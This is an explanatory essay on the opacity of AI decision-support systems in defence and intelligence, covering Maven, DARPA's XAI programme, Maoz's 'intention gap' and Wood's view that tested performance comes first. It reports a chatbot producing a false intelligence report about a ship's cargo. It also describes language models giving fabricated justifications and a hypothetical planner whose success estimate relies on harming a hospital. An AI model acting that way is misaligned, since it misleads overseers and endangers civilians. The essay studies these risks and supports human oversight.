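# Explainability of black-box AI in national security decisions

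## What makes an AI decision in defence or intelligence a black box

People can see the inputs and outputs of a black box but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. Many of the machine learning systems that armed forces and intelligence agencies now rely on are black boxes. Most of these are decision-support systems, which give people assessments, options or targets to decide on but do not act themselves. The operator is the analyst, staff officer or commander who uses the output. Operators may have to make life-or-death decisions based on an output that neither they nor the engineers who built the system can fully explain.

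The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for organising intelligence and choosing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Much of the public detail comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper draws on official demonstrations, company documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

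### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

Take an imagined case that follows those public descriptions: a drone films a missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood.

The platform combines the video with many other feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among the feeds. The officer sees all this on a single map, which can hide the age and origin of each layer and cannot show information that never reached it. For example, in 2026 US forces struck a building in the Iranian city of Minab that had become a school. An analyst had written a note on the building in 2019, but it was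 stored in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, a technology news site.

Next, a computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video and draws a labelled yellow box around it. The officer can confirm or reject the label by looking at the picture, but the box does not show whether the model responded to the launch tube or to the clearing around it. If the model missed a second launcher two fields away, no box appears there, so an officer who spends the shift checking boxes will catch false alarms far more easily than missed launchers.

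The next step is ranking. A recommendation algorithm proposes weapons for the strike and puts them in order, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This part need not be a black box, since an officer could redo the arithmetic. The ordering of targets is less transparent. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that senior officials described the Pentagon as relying on Maven to identify top-priority targets, and The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of them and sorted them by importance. Importance is not a physical quantity like fuel, so some person or training process has to turn it into a number. That number is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what people want. The officer sees the launcher's place on a list, but the screen may not show why it was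 ranked there.

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, now turns the material into prose. Al-Monitor (2026) says this step opened Maven to a far wider range of users because they could question it in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can process thousands of detections and find patterns across time. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, relays BBC interviews in which people familiar with the work said that Claude and other models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. A senior officer may have only that page to judge the case by, and although it reads fluently, it does not show which detections the model left out or why the launcher is described as "probably" rather than "possibly"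 active.

Finally, a person must approve the output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement called a human in the loop. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user selects a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface. But the person approving relies on whatever the earlier steps left on the screen. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much checking goes on in practice. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by researchers at a British defence institute, concludes that the degree of human oversight over AI functions in the Iran campaign remains unclear.

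### Why nobody can read a trained network like a program

An older kind of targeting software might contain a rule that a programmer wrote, such as "if the vehicle is longer than ten metres and carries a tube, flag it". When the software flags a vehicle, an auditor can find the rule and give the reason.

The vision and language models in a platform like Maven are neural networks, and they contain no such line. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a set of numbers *x* (pixel values, say, or the outputs of earlier units), multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds the results and an offset *b*, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

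*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Engineers choose the layout of the units, but training sets the weights. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in its output, then shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network puts boxes around launchers. Whatever rule it follows is spread across millions of weights in a typical image model and billions or more in a large language model. Engineers can read every weight, but no single weight stands for "launcher" and each contributes to many different outputs, so they cannot tell from the weights why a box appeared.

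The black-box problem is different from secrecy, though people often confuse the two. Companies keep their models' weights as trade secrets and governments classify their data, so outsiders cannot examine the system. Full disclosure would let them examine it, but would not show them how it reaches its decisions.

The standard example of what a model's weights can conceal is a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), from PNNL, a US government laboratory that works on detecting nuclear explosions, describes how the program seemed to have learned the difference but failed miserably on a new batch of photographs. Most of the husky pictures came from indoors and most of the wolf pictures from outdoors, and the program had learned to sort backgrounds. In the better-known version, it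 labels any animal in front of snow a wolf. In both versions, the program had been giving right answers for a wrong reason, and no accuracy score could reveal this as long as the test pictures had the same pattern of backgrounds as the training pictures.

The story PNNL uses to argue for explanation also supports testing, since a test on new pictures exposed the failure before explanation located the cause. But such tests need new data, and Tom Grimes, a PNNL scientist, points out that national security teams often lack the data they would like. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and an enemy has good reason to create such settings. For example, a detector that had learned to spot concrete parking pads instead of launchers would seem to work until the launchers moved into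 the woods.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

The husky program is an image classifier with a single task. It chooses from a short list of labels, and anyone who knows the right label can check its answer, even though its reasons are obscure. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that narrow systems like this stay fixed once fielded, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly.

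A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it, including the wording of the question and any documents the user has supplied. Its training data range from web pages to books and computer code. Many of the questions analysts ask it, such as "what is this unit preparing to do?", have answers that cannot be checked in time to be useful. Unlike an image classifier, which may only draw a box around an object, a language model can give reasons for its answer when asked. Some models also write out their reasoning before the answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. The operator then has an explanation in plain English, but it was produced by the same unreadable weights as the answer.

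An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It searches a database or runs a program, takes in the result and generates the next step. Maven has a feature, Agent Studio, for building agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the Iran war and deployed them in Maven, using a Palantir product that directs and retrains agents. The count comes from one official's interview with one outlet. One of the tools gave the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, work that had taken four or five people hours. The US Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help small units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику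 и морские беспилотники* in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, which cites an American audit.

An agent's behaviour takes more explaining than a classifier's because each step feeds the next. An early misreading can shape twenty later actions, and the operator may see only the last of them. Agents can leave a log of every search and command, which is more than a classifier offers, but the log does not explain why the agent took those actions.

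### Four words that people confuse

Writers on this subject often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and sometimes use "traceability" for both, but it is useful to distinguish the three terms.

*Explainability* is how well someone can account for a system's output in terms its user understands. Emily Mace, a scientist at PNNL, searches thousands of signals for the few that might come from nuclear activity. She judges them by pulse shape, timing, duration and place of origin. A detector would be explainable to her if its makers could account for each alert in those terms.

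*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings. Suppose engineers found the group of units in a launcher detector that responds to launch tubes, and showed that the yellow boxes vanish when they switch those units off. They would have interpreted a piece of the model, but this might not help the officer at the screen.

*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version and human actions led to a decision. After a strike on the wrong building, an investigator with good records can establish which satellite image the model processed, which version of the model was running and who approved the strike. The investigator may still not know why the model marked that building.

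An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. Suppose a language model rates a convoy as hostile and cites the convoy's route, but a loaded word in the analyst's question caused the rating. The explanation is unfaithful, even though it is clear and relevant. CSET lists fabricated justifications among the ways language models can mislead military users. The risk is greatest for post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output.

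### Three questions, and a ship

Much of the public argument conflates three questions: why the system produced a particular output, whether it is pursuing what the operator intends, and who is accountable for the result.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. A tool that ranked targets only by how fast aircraft could reach them would be fully explainable, but it would be the wrong tool for a commander who wanted to stop missile launches. In a real incident from spring 2026, the question that had an answer was who was responsible.

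During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered where it had come from, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to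 seize Chinese ship*. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not comment.

The Pentagon's standing position is that the operator and the operator's superiors, not the software, must answer for whether the use of an AI tool is lawful, an official told CNN's Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Officials could also trace the report back to a chatbot and an analyst once they looked. But these accounts don't explain why the model identified the cargo as it did, or establish whether the system was doing what the analyst meant. The analyst presumably wanted to know what was on the ship. A language model whose training rewards plausible text may instead supply a plausible cargo,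 and the difference is very hard to spot in the format of an official report.

### How widely such systems are in use

Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Since October, every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves, has had access. These figures cover all users, not only those who pick targets. The Marines file their routine situation reports through a Maven application, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes the platform's expansion into supply chains, force readiness and budgeting. NATO allies also use it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own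 decision-support systems.

The best-known use is the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Lyngaas, citing several people familiar with the operations, describes a smaller role, with Claude as one of the tools that sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The difference matters because Maven's vision models detect objects without a language model, and RUSI stresses that no single algorithm turns raw data into an approved target. The public reports do not show how much Claude contributed to any one nomination.

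That arrangement has since ended. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and in October 2026 a spokesperson said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. By then the Pentagon had cleared eight AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks, up from one. The model can therefore change while the interface stays the same, and what operators learned about the old model's typical mistakes may not hold for the new one.

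People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some hold that nobody should use such a system for grave decisions until people can understand its reasons and aims. Others reply that a system proven reliable in tests is better, even if nobody can explain it, than an explainable one that errs more often. Many in the current Pentagon leadership see delay as the greater risk, because rivals will not wait, and would let commanders set the limits. Their sharpest critics argue that haste and secrecy defeat human control by leaving the person who approves a decision without the time or information to refuse it.

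## The view that a system's reasons and aims must be understood before it is used

People who would keep black-box AI out of grave decisions start from the premise that an officer's approval protects people only if the officer knows what it covers. The best-known recent version of their argument is Uri Maoz's essay *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War* (2026). Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies human intentions, published it in MIT Technology Review in April, about seven weeks after the US campaign against Iran began.

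### How the argument runs

Maoz begins by arguing that an advanced AI system has to interpret its objective. The instruction "Destroy the munitions factory", for example, does not specify which building to hit, how much damage counts as destruction or what must stay standing, so the system decides these details itself.

Operators leave many such gaps in their instructions, especially under pressure. A planner with twenty minutes will name the target and the deadline and skip the rest, partly because a human subordinate would fill it in sensibly. A sergeant, for example, would know without being told that the hospital next door is off limits. A machine may give no weight to what was left unstated, so it can follow its instructions exactly and still do something its operator would have forbidden.

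The operator then receives a plan, and perhaps an estimate of its success, but cannot see how the system filled the gaps. Maoz uses the term *intention gap* for the difference between a system's aim and what its operator believes that aim to be. Where this gap exists, an officer approves a plan without knowing its aim. Adding a second approver or more time does not help unless it also brings better information, so Maoz regards the human in the loop as an illusion of control.

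### The munitions factory

Maoz's example is a strike on an enemy munitions factory. The AI system picks a building where munitions are stored and reports a 92% chance of success, because the munitions would explode and wreck the site. The factory is a legitimate target and the number is high, so the operator approves. But the 92% estimate also depends on the explosions badly damaging a nearby children's hospital, since emergency crews would rush there and leave the factory to burn down.

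Some invented numbers show how this could produce the 92%. Suppose the explosions alone destroy the factory in 80% of cases. In the other 20% they start a fire that crews could put out, but the damage to the hospital draws the crews away in 60% of those cases. Then:

*P*(success) = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92

Twelve of the 92 percentage points come from harming the hospital. A plan that spared it would score 80% and rank lower, though almost any officer would prefer it. The 92% is a correct estimate of the chance that the factory burns, but it leaves out how the plan destroys it and the harm to the patients. More of the usual testing would not expose this problem, because a tester who simulated the strike a thousand times and counted ruined factories would find about 920 and pass the system as accurate.

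A thought experiment can show that such a gap is possible, but not how often it occurs. Real targeting staffs also have maps, legal advisers and tables for estimating civilian harm, and an officer who noticed the hospital might well ask about it. But a table that covers only the bomb's blast would omit harm from the enemy's stock exploding, and the officer would have to work out the rest of the chain of events without help.

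### DARPA's questions

The demand for AI systems to give reasons predates today's language models. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which invited proposals for a new programme. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print out their steps, but they were expensive and brittle. The machine learning systems that replaced them worked better but explained less, and DARPA expected the lack of explanation to limit their value to the armed forces.

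*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, lists the questions users could not yet answer. The first two were "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The others were when the system succeeds or fails, when the user can trust it, and how to correct an error. The officer using the launcher detector would need to know why it drew a box around this vehicle and not the fuel truck beside it, and whether it works in snow.

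DARPA wanted explanations to help users "appropriately trust" a system, so a good explanation might lead an officer to trust it less. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add that an explainable system should convey how it will behave in future. They hold that only experiments with human users can measure whether an explanation works.

DARPA proposed three ways to make AI systems explainable. Engineers could alter deep neural networks so that they learn features people can name, use simpler or more structured models from the start, or probe a finished black box from outside and build an approximate, readable copy of it. DARPA acknowledged that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. A commander who insists on a readable model may therefore have to accept more errors, and people who hold this view have to justify that tradeoff.

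Testing alone could largely answer the questions about success, failure and trust. Maoz asks for more than DARPA did, because none of DARPA's six questions is about what the system is trying to achieve. In the factory example, the system could give a true and relevant reason for its choice, the stored munitions, without mentioning the hospital.

### When the output is evidence

An intelligence analyst usually has to reach a judgement and defend it to people who will act on it. DARPA used such an analyst as its first example of a user who needs to know a system's reasons. Gunning and Aha note that the algorithms that search large amounts of data for suspicious activity often raise false alarms. The analyst must decide whether each alert supports or contradicts a hypothesis.

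An analyst assessing a human source asks how the person came to know, how reliable their earlier reports were and what they stand to gain. The analyst can learn much less about an unexplained model output. If a model puts the chance that a convoy carries missile parts at 85%, that output adds almost nothing if the model relied on a telephone intercept the analyst has already counted, but it may add a great deal if the model relied on satellite images the analyst has never seen. Without the model's reasons, the analyst cannot tell which it used and may count the same intercept twice. In the case of the Chinese ship, the standard intelligence report format hid even the fact that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

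Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that agencies should evaluate AI results as critically as any other source, because they must be able to explain how they reached their conclusions. To do this, they need to know a system's training data, biases, confidence levels and failure modes, which companies often want to keep confidential.

The case for requiring explanations is strongest where examples are rare. In PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), the scientist Mark Greaves compares Amazon's guess that he wants a lawn mower with an estimate of whether a country has a nuclear weapon. Amazon has vast amounts of data, and a bad guess does little harm. There are few nuclear programmes, so a system that assesses them has few examples to learn from or be tested on. Greaves wants such a system to produce explanations that experts can check against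 what they know.

### What official bodies ask for

One of the five AI principles the US Defense Department adopted in 2020 is that systems be "traceable". The department's definition requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology" and of how it was developed and used. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, repeated the five principles in a later memorandum, according to Wash100's *DOD Releases Memorandum on Responsible AI; Kathleen Hicks Quoted*.

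NATO's 2021 principles combine explainability and traceability, and state that applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Under the British defence ministry's 2022 principles, relevant individuals should "appropriately" understand both systems and their outputs. Because both texts say "appropriately", each government can decide how much understanding is enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter but narrower position. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". People might predict a weapon's effects without knowing its reasons, and the proposed ban does not cover decision-support systems. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) notes that the committee also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. None of these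 four statements explicitly requires anyone to establish a system's aims.

As of late 2026, the American commitment looks the least secure. The Pentagon's January AI strategy subtitles its section on "responsible AI" "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Defense One, 2026). In a memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI. Such benchmarks would test a model's answers, not how it arrived at them.

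In June President Trump replaced the previous national security memorandum on AI. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, summarises the new rules as requiring systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A steerable system should at least follow its operator's aims, but the list does not include explanation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the update has appeared, or how much force the 2020 principles still have.

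Traceability has made more progress in the narrow sense of keeping records. Pentagon rules in force since 8 September require software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But the rules apply to writing and testing software, not to recommending targets. NATO reaffirmed its principles in 2024, and Britain issued detailed instructions for applying its own that year. Neither appears to have withdrawn them since. The Red Cross still seeks a treaty.

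### What Maoz wants done

Maoz wants much more research into how AI systems work inside, with engineers working alongside scientists who study human intentions. The engineering half is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to break a network into parts that people can understand. So far they can do this only partly.

He also proposes auditor systems, more transparent AIs that would monitor a black box while it runs. An auditor might warn the officer that the factory plan depends on damage to the hospital. But someone would have to show that the auditor reliably detects such problems, and an auditor built from another large neural network would need auditing too.

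Third, he demands that lawmakers require tests of a system's intentions as well as its performance. A simple version of such a test needs no access to the model's internals. A tester could run the factory plan again on a map with the hospital moved ten kilometres away. With the invented numbers above, the estimate would drop from 92% to 80%, showing that the plan relied on the harm. If the estimate stayed at 92%, the harm was a by-product, which is still a reason to reject the plan but a different fault in the system. However, the tester must already suspect the hospital, and a city map contains thousands of other things to move. Interpretability could help the tester choose which ones to try.

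### Is "intention" the wrong word?

*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, supports interpretability research but objects to his vocabulary. It argues that looking for intentions in software is a category error, because a language model does not decide to hit a school any more than a thermostat wants a room to be warm. It recommends measuring how often systems fail and under what conditions.

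The reply's main example is the school in Minab. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence, which knowing a system's aims would not have corrected. This is a fair reason not to cite Minab as proof of the intention gap. But the reply also assumes that a model helped select the school, while the confirmation it cites is only that AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign. And one failure caused by old data does not rule out failures caused by misread objectives.

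Researchers have no agreed definition of intention. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the researchers who wrote a standard textbook on multi-agent systems described the attempt to define it formally as "the road to hell". Several definitions do not require a conscious mind. *Instrumental Robots* uses one from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, under which a system must have states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how those surroundings should be, and the capacity to act when the two differ. A Go-playing program probably meets this definition. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law routinely infers or imputes intent to assign blame.

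The charge of category error would therefore be serious only if Maoz's warning required machines to have inner experiences, which it does not. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a harder objection. People can predict an animal's behaviour by attributing intentions to it, but this does not show that the animal has any. The same may be true of AI. Researchers who search a network for its intentions might then find none, which would be a bigger problem for Maoz's research programme than for his warning.

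The warning also holds if "objective" replaces "intention" throughout. The planning system maximised the chance of destroying the factory, whereas the operator wanted the highest chance possible without harming the hospital. Such a mismatch in objectives can sometimes be fixed easily, without neuroscience. If engineers wrote the objective as a formula, an auditor can read it, notice that it omits harm to civilians and add a term for it.

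A trained network's objective is harder to establish, because "objective" can mean either what engineers trained the network to do or what it learned to do. Engineers know the first but may not know the second. The husky program's makers trained it to reduce labelling errors, and it learned to sort images by their backgrounds. An officer can look up the training objective in the documentation, but the plan on the screen depends on what the network learned.

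## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

People who put testing first think that a known error rate does more to protect civilians and soldiers than an explanation of how the network reaches its outputs. An officer can find out how often a network is wrong without knowing what it has learned. Soldiers already trust their lives to engines and guard dogs without being able to explain how they work.

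The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) defends a moderate version of this view in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. He argues that explanation helps the engineers who build and repair military AI far more than the people who use it in combat.

### Which systems Wood thinks need explaining

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio emissions typical of radars and jammers. A ship's close-in defence gun picks out threats mainly by their speed and heading. A sailor who knows when the gun works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly, and Wood sees no need for it to be explainable. Other weapons use AI so simple that engineers can read it.

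Some opaque systems are also acceptable because their unexpected decisions are unlikely to hurt bystanders. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several aspects of close-range air combat. Nobody can fully trace why such a pilot turns when it does, but its opponent in a dogfight is very unlikely to be a civilian aircraft.

That leaves opaque weapon systems whose mistakes could kill the wrong people. If such a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might meet, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. A human supervisor may have only seconds to read an explanation. A short one may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take a computer scientist to understand.

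Explanations can also mislead. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier produced heatmaps showing which parts of a dog photograph counted towards each possible label. The map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin, however, concluded from such failures that models for high-stakes decisions should be built to be readable from the start.

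Wood also worries that explainability will become a "check box". Commanders might assume that anyone can operate a system that explains itself, and cut the training that makes operators competent. He cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units rather than opaque software. The case shows that people can misuse a system that engineers understand, but it does not show that explanations would be useless when nobody understands the system.

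Wood assumes that developers act in good faith and review new weapons for legality, that they set systems to favor missing a real target over hitting a false one, and that the systems do not keep learning in the field. The last assumption is weaker for a platform like Maven than for a missile, because even if a language model learns nothing in the field, the supplier can update it or the Pentagon can replace it, as it did with Anthropic's. Wood also wrote that most military AI was simple. Now that Maven includes language models and is so widely used, opaque systems are no longer a small share of military AI.

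### Getting to know a system as a handler knows a dog

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that people who work with opaque systems rely on familiarity rather than explanation, and see themselves as handlers, like soldiers with combat assault dogs, instead of users.

Wood's own dog, a Labrador called Buddy, sniffs in at least six ways that Wood can tell apart. One of them means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it before Wood can stop him. An animal psychologist may know far more about dogs but would predict Buddy's behaviour less well than Wood does. Written instructions would not help a stranger much either, because "faster and more frantic" sniffing means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally.

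Handlers would start working with an AI system while engineers were still training it. They would learn what data it was trained on, what mistakes it made and how the engineers corrected them. They would also try to trick or break the system. With the launcher detector, for example, a handler might park a logging truck at the edge of a wood, drape a net over it and find that the yellow box appears at dusk but not at noon. The handler would then take the system on operations and help repair it afterwards. Wood compares an officer who receives a finished system to someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey a stranger.

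Wood treats trust as having several parts, drawing on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people judge whether to trust someone by asking if they are reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A targeting system could find and hit vehicles every time while taking no account of the civilians beside them. Another might strike less often because its designers made it hold back near civilians. A test that counted only hits would favour the first system, just as a count of ruined factories would favour the plan in Maoz's example, so testers also have to measure restraint.

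Wood lists several ways the comparison with dogs fails. A dog makes its mistakes alone, whereas a networked model can repeat one mistake across hundreds of machines. A handler can learn to spot the fear or frenzy that leads a dog astray. An AI system may fail because of jamming or training data that an enemy tampered with, so the handler must look for different signs, and there may be none. Soldiers can also become too attached to a robot. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. As a remedy, he suggests pairing the handler with a program that can move from one replaceable machine to the next.

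He calls the proposal a sketch, and it would be hard to apply to Maven. Instincts need feedback, and a dog handler often sees within minutes whether the dog was right. An officer who approves a strike may not learn what was in the building until weeks later, if ever. Private companies train the large language models, so few officers could take part in the training. The approach suits a small team with its own drones much better than a headquarters that rents a model.

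### When to hand over a decision

A commander who is familiar with a system still has to decide when to use it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) start from the position that, all else being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system.

The exception depends on their idea that judgement is a finite resource that runs down with fatigue and overload and recovers with rest. In their example, a commander faces an enemy that is mobilising aircraft and ground units. She can cope for now, but she expects that a second front would leave her unable to make sound decisions. If conventional software and other people cannot relieve her, she may hand some tasks to an opaque system, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles, so that she can concentrate on decisions that need more thought.

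A decision-maker's own weaknesses limit how she may use an AI system. If she understands the system only partly, she should limit its use to a small area and a short period. If she is tired, she should wait if she can. If she lacks the honesty to see her own limits, her superior should take the decision away from her. Explanations are still useful because they can help her choose the limits on the system's use.

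Wood and Rebera also consider whether reliance on AI will erode commanders' skills. They argue that a commander who uses it only when necessary will keep practising. They illustrate this with an imaginary meter that runs from 100 to 0, on which a commander who delegates tasks and finishes the day well above zero has delegated too much. But they admit they have no sure remedy if the same task always goes to the machine first.

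Nobody can measure how much judgement a commander has left, so she must estimate it with the same judgement that is declining. If she ends up with almost none, she can't check the machine's work. The strict default is still useful because it shows that people can doubt explanation without favouring wider use of AI. Maven's rapid spread suggests that the Pentagon doesn't follow such a default.

### Testing each part, and the missile comparison

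The forum reply to Maoz that objected to the word "intention" proposes that developers split the targeting pipeline into small models with one job each, and test them. One model would estimate harm to civilians, and testers could measure how often it missed people who were there. Another would only check whether the data behind a target were out of date, a check that the reply suggests could have prevented the Minab strike. A third would compare each case with the rules of engagement and return its finding in a fixed format.

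Under this view, the armed forces would publish each model's error rate and known weaknesses, and an independent body would try to make the model fail. The military would field it only if it clearly outperformed the people who now do the job, under the conditions in which they work. Proponents use people as the baseline because human decisions are opaque too. Analysts piece together fragments of intercepted signals, and commanders read slides that reduce hours of confusion to a few points.

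A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes a similar case in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. Officials would accredit a model for one use at a time instead of declaring it safe for all government use. General-purpose models might direct the work, but narrow, tested tools would carry it out. The author points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires rigorous verification and realistic operational tests. However, that directive covers weapon systems and may not cover software that only recommends targets.

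Splitting the pipeline makes errors easier to locate, but a pipeline of accurate models can still be much less accurate than each model in it. Suppose five models each give the right answer 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and any single error spoils the result. The pipeline is then right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The figure will be higher if some of the models catch each other's mistakes, but only a test of the whole pipeline can show by how much. An enemy can also use published error rates to choose where to attack. A classified report to an independent body would reduce that risk, but it would not allow the public scrutiny that the reply calls for.

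Proponents of this view reject the objection that nobody can be accountable for a system they do not understand. They argue that a naval officer who orders a Tomahawk strike does not have to understand the guidance algorithm. She has to know what the missile can do, how it fails and what rules govern its use, and she is accountable for the decision to launch it.

This is a fair description of what armed forces expect of officers, but missiles are unusually well suited to testing. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains that missiles, tanks and ships obey well-understood physical laws. Engineers can simulate a missile's flight and check the simulation against real launches. They have no comparable laws for a crowd or an enemy commander. The paper cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except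 those based on physics.

The launcher detector falls somewhere in between. No physical law defines what makes a picture show a launcher, but people can go and check whether one is there, so testers can count the detector's errors. A model that predicts where the launcher will go next is much less like the missile. The comparison also omits that the missile's engineers understand its guidance algorithm, even though the officer may not, and can trace a fault and fix it. Nobody understands a large neural network in that way.

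### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose that the launcher detector makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

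*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. At a rate of 1%, a staff that nominated 1,000 targets in a day would make about ten mistakes. To rule out rates above one in 1,000, testers need 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in 10,000 they need 30,000. If one of the 300 trials fails, they can rule out only rates above about 1.6%.

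The trials must also be independent. Three hundred pictures of launchers may come from only ten sites, with thirty taken at each on the same afternoon. If the detector tends to get all the pictures from a site right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to ten trials than 300. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. An officer who hears only "300 tests, no failures" cannot tell whether the trials were independent.

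Explanation can make testing more efficient. An engineer who finds that the detector responds to concrete parking pads knows to test it on launchers in woods. A few dozen pictures of those may reveal more than another thousand from the original sites. This fits Wood's view that explanations are most valuable to designers.

### When the operation differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials resemble the operation. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Conditions can also change over time. In 2020, models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail as the pandemic changed people's habits.

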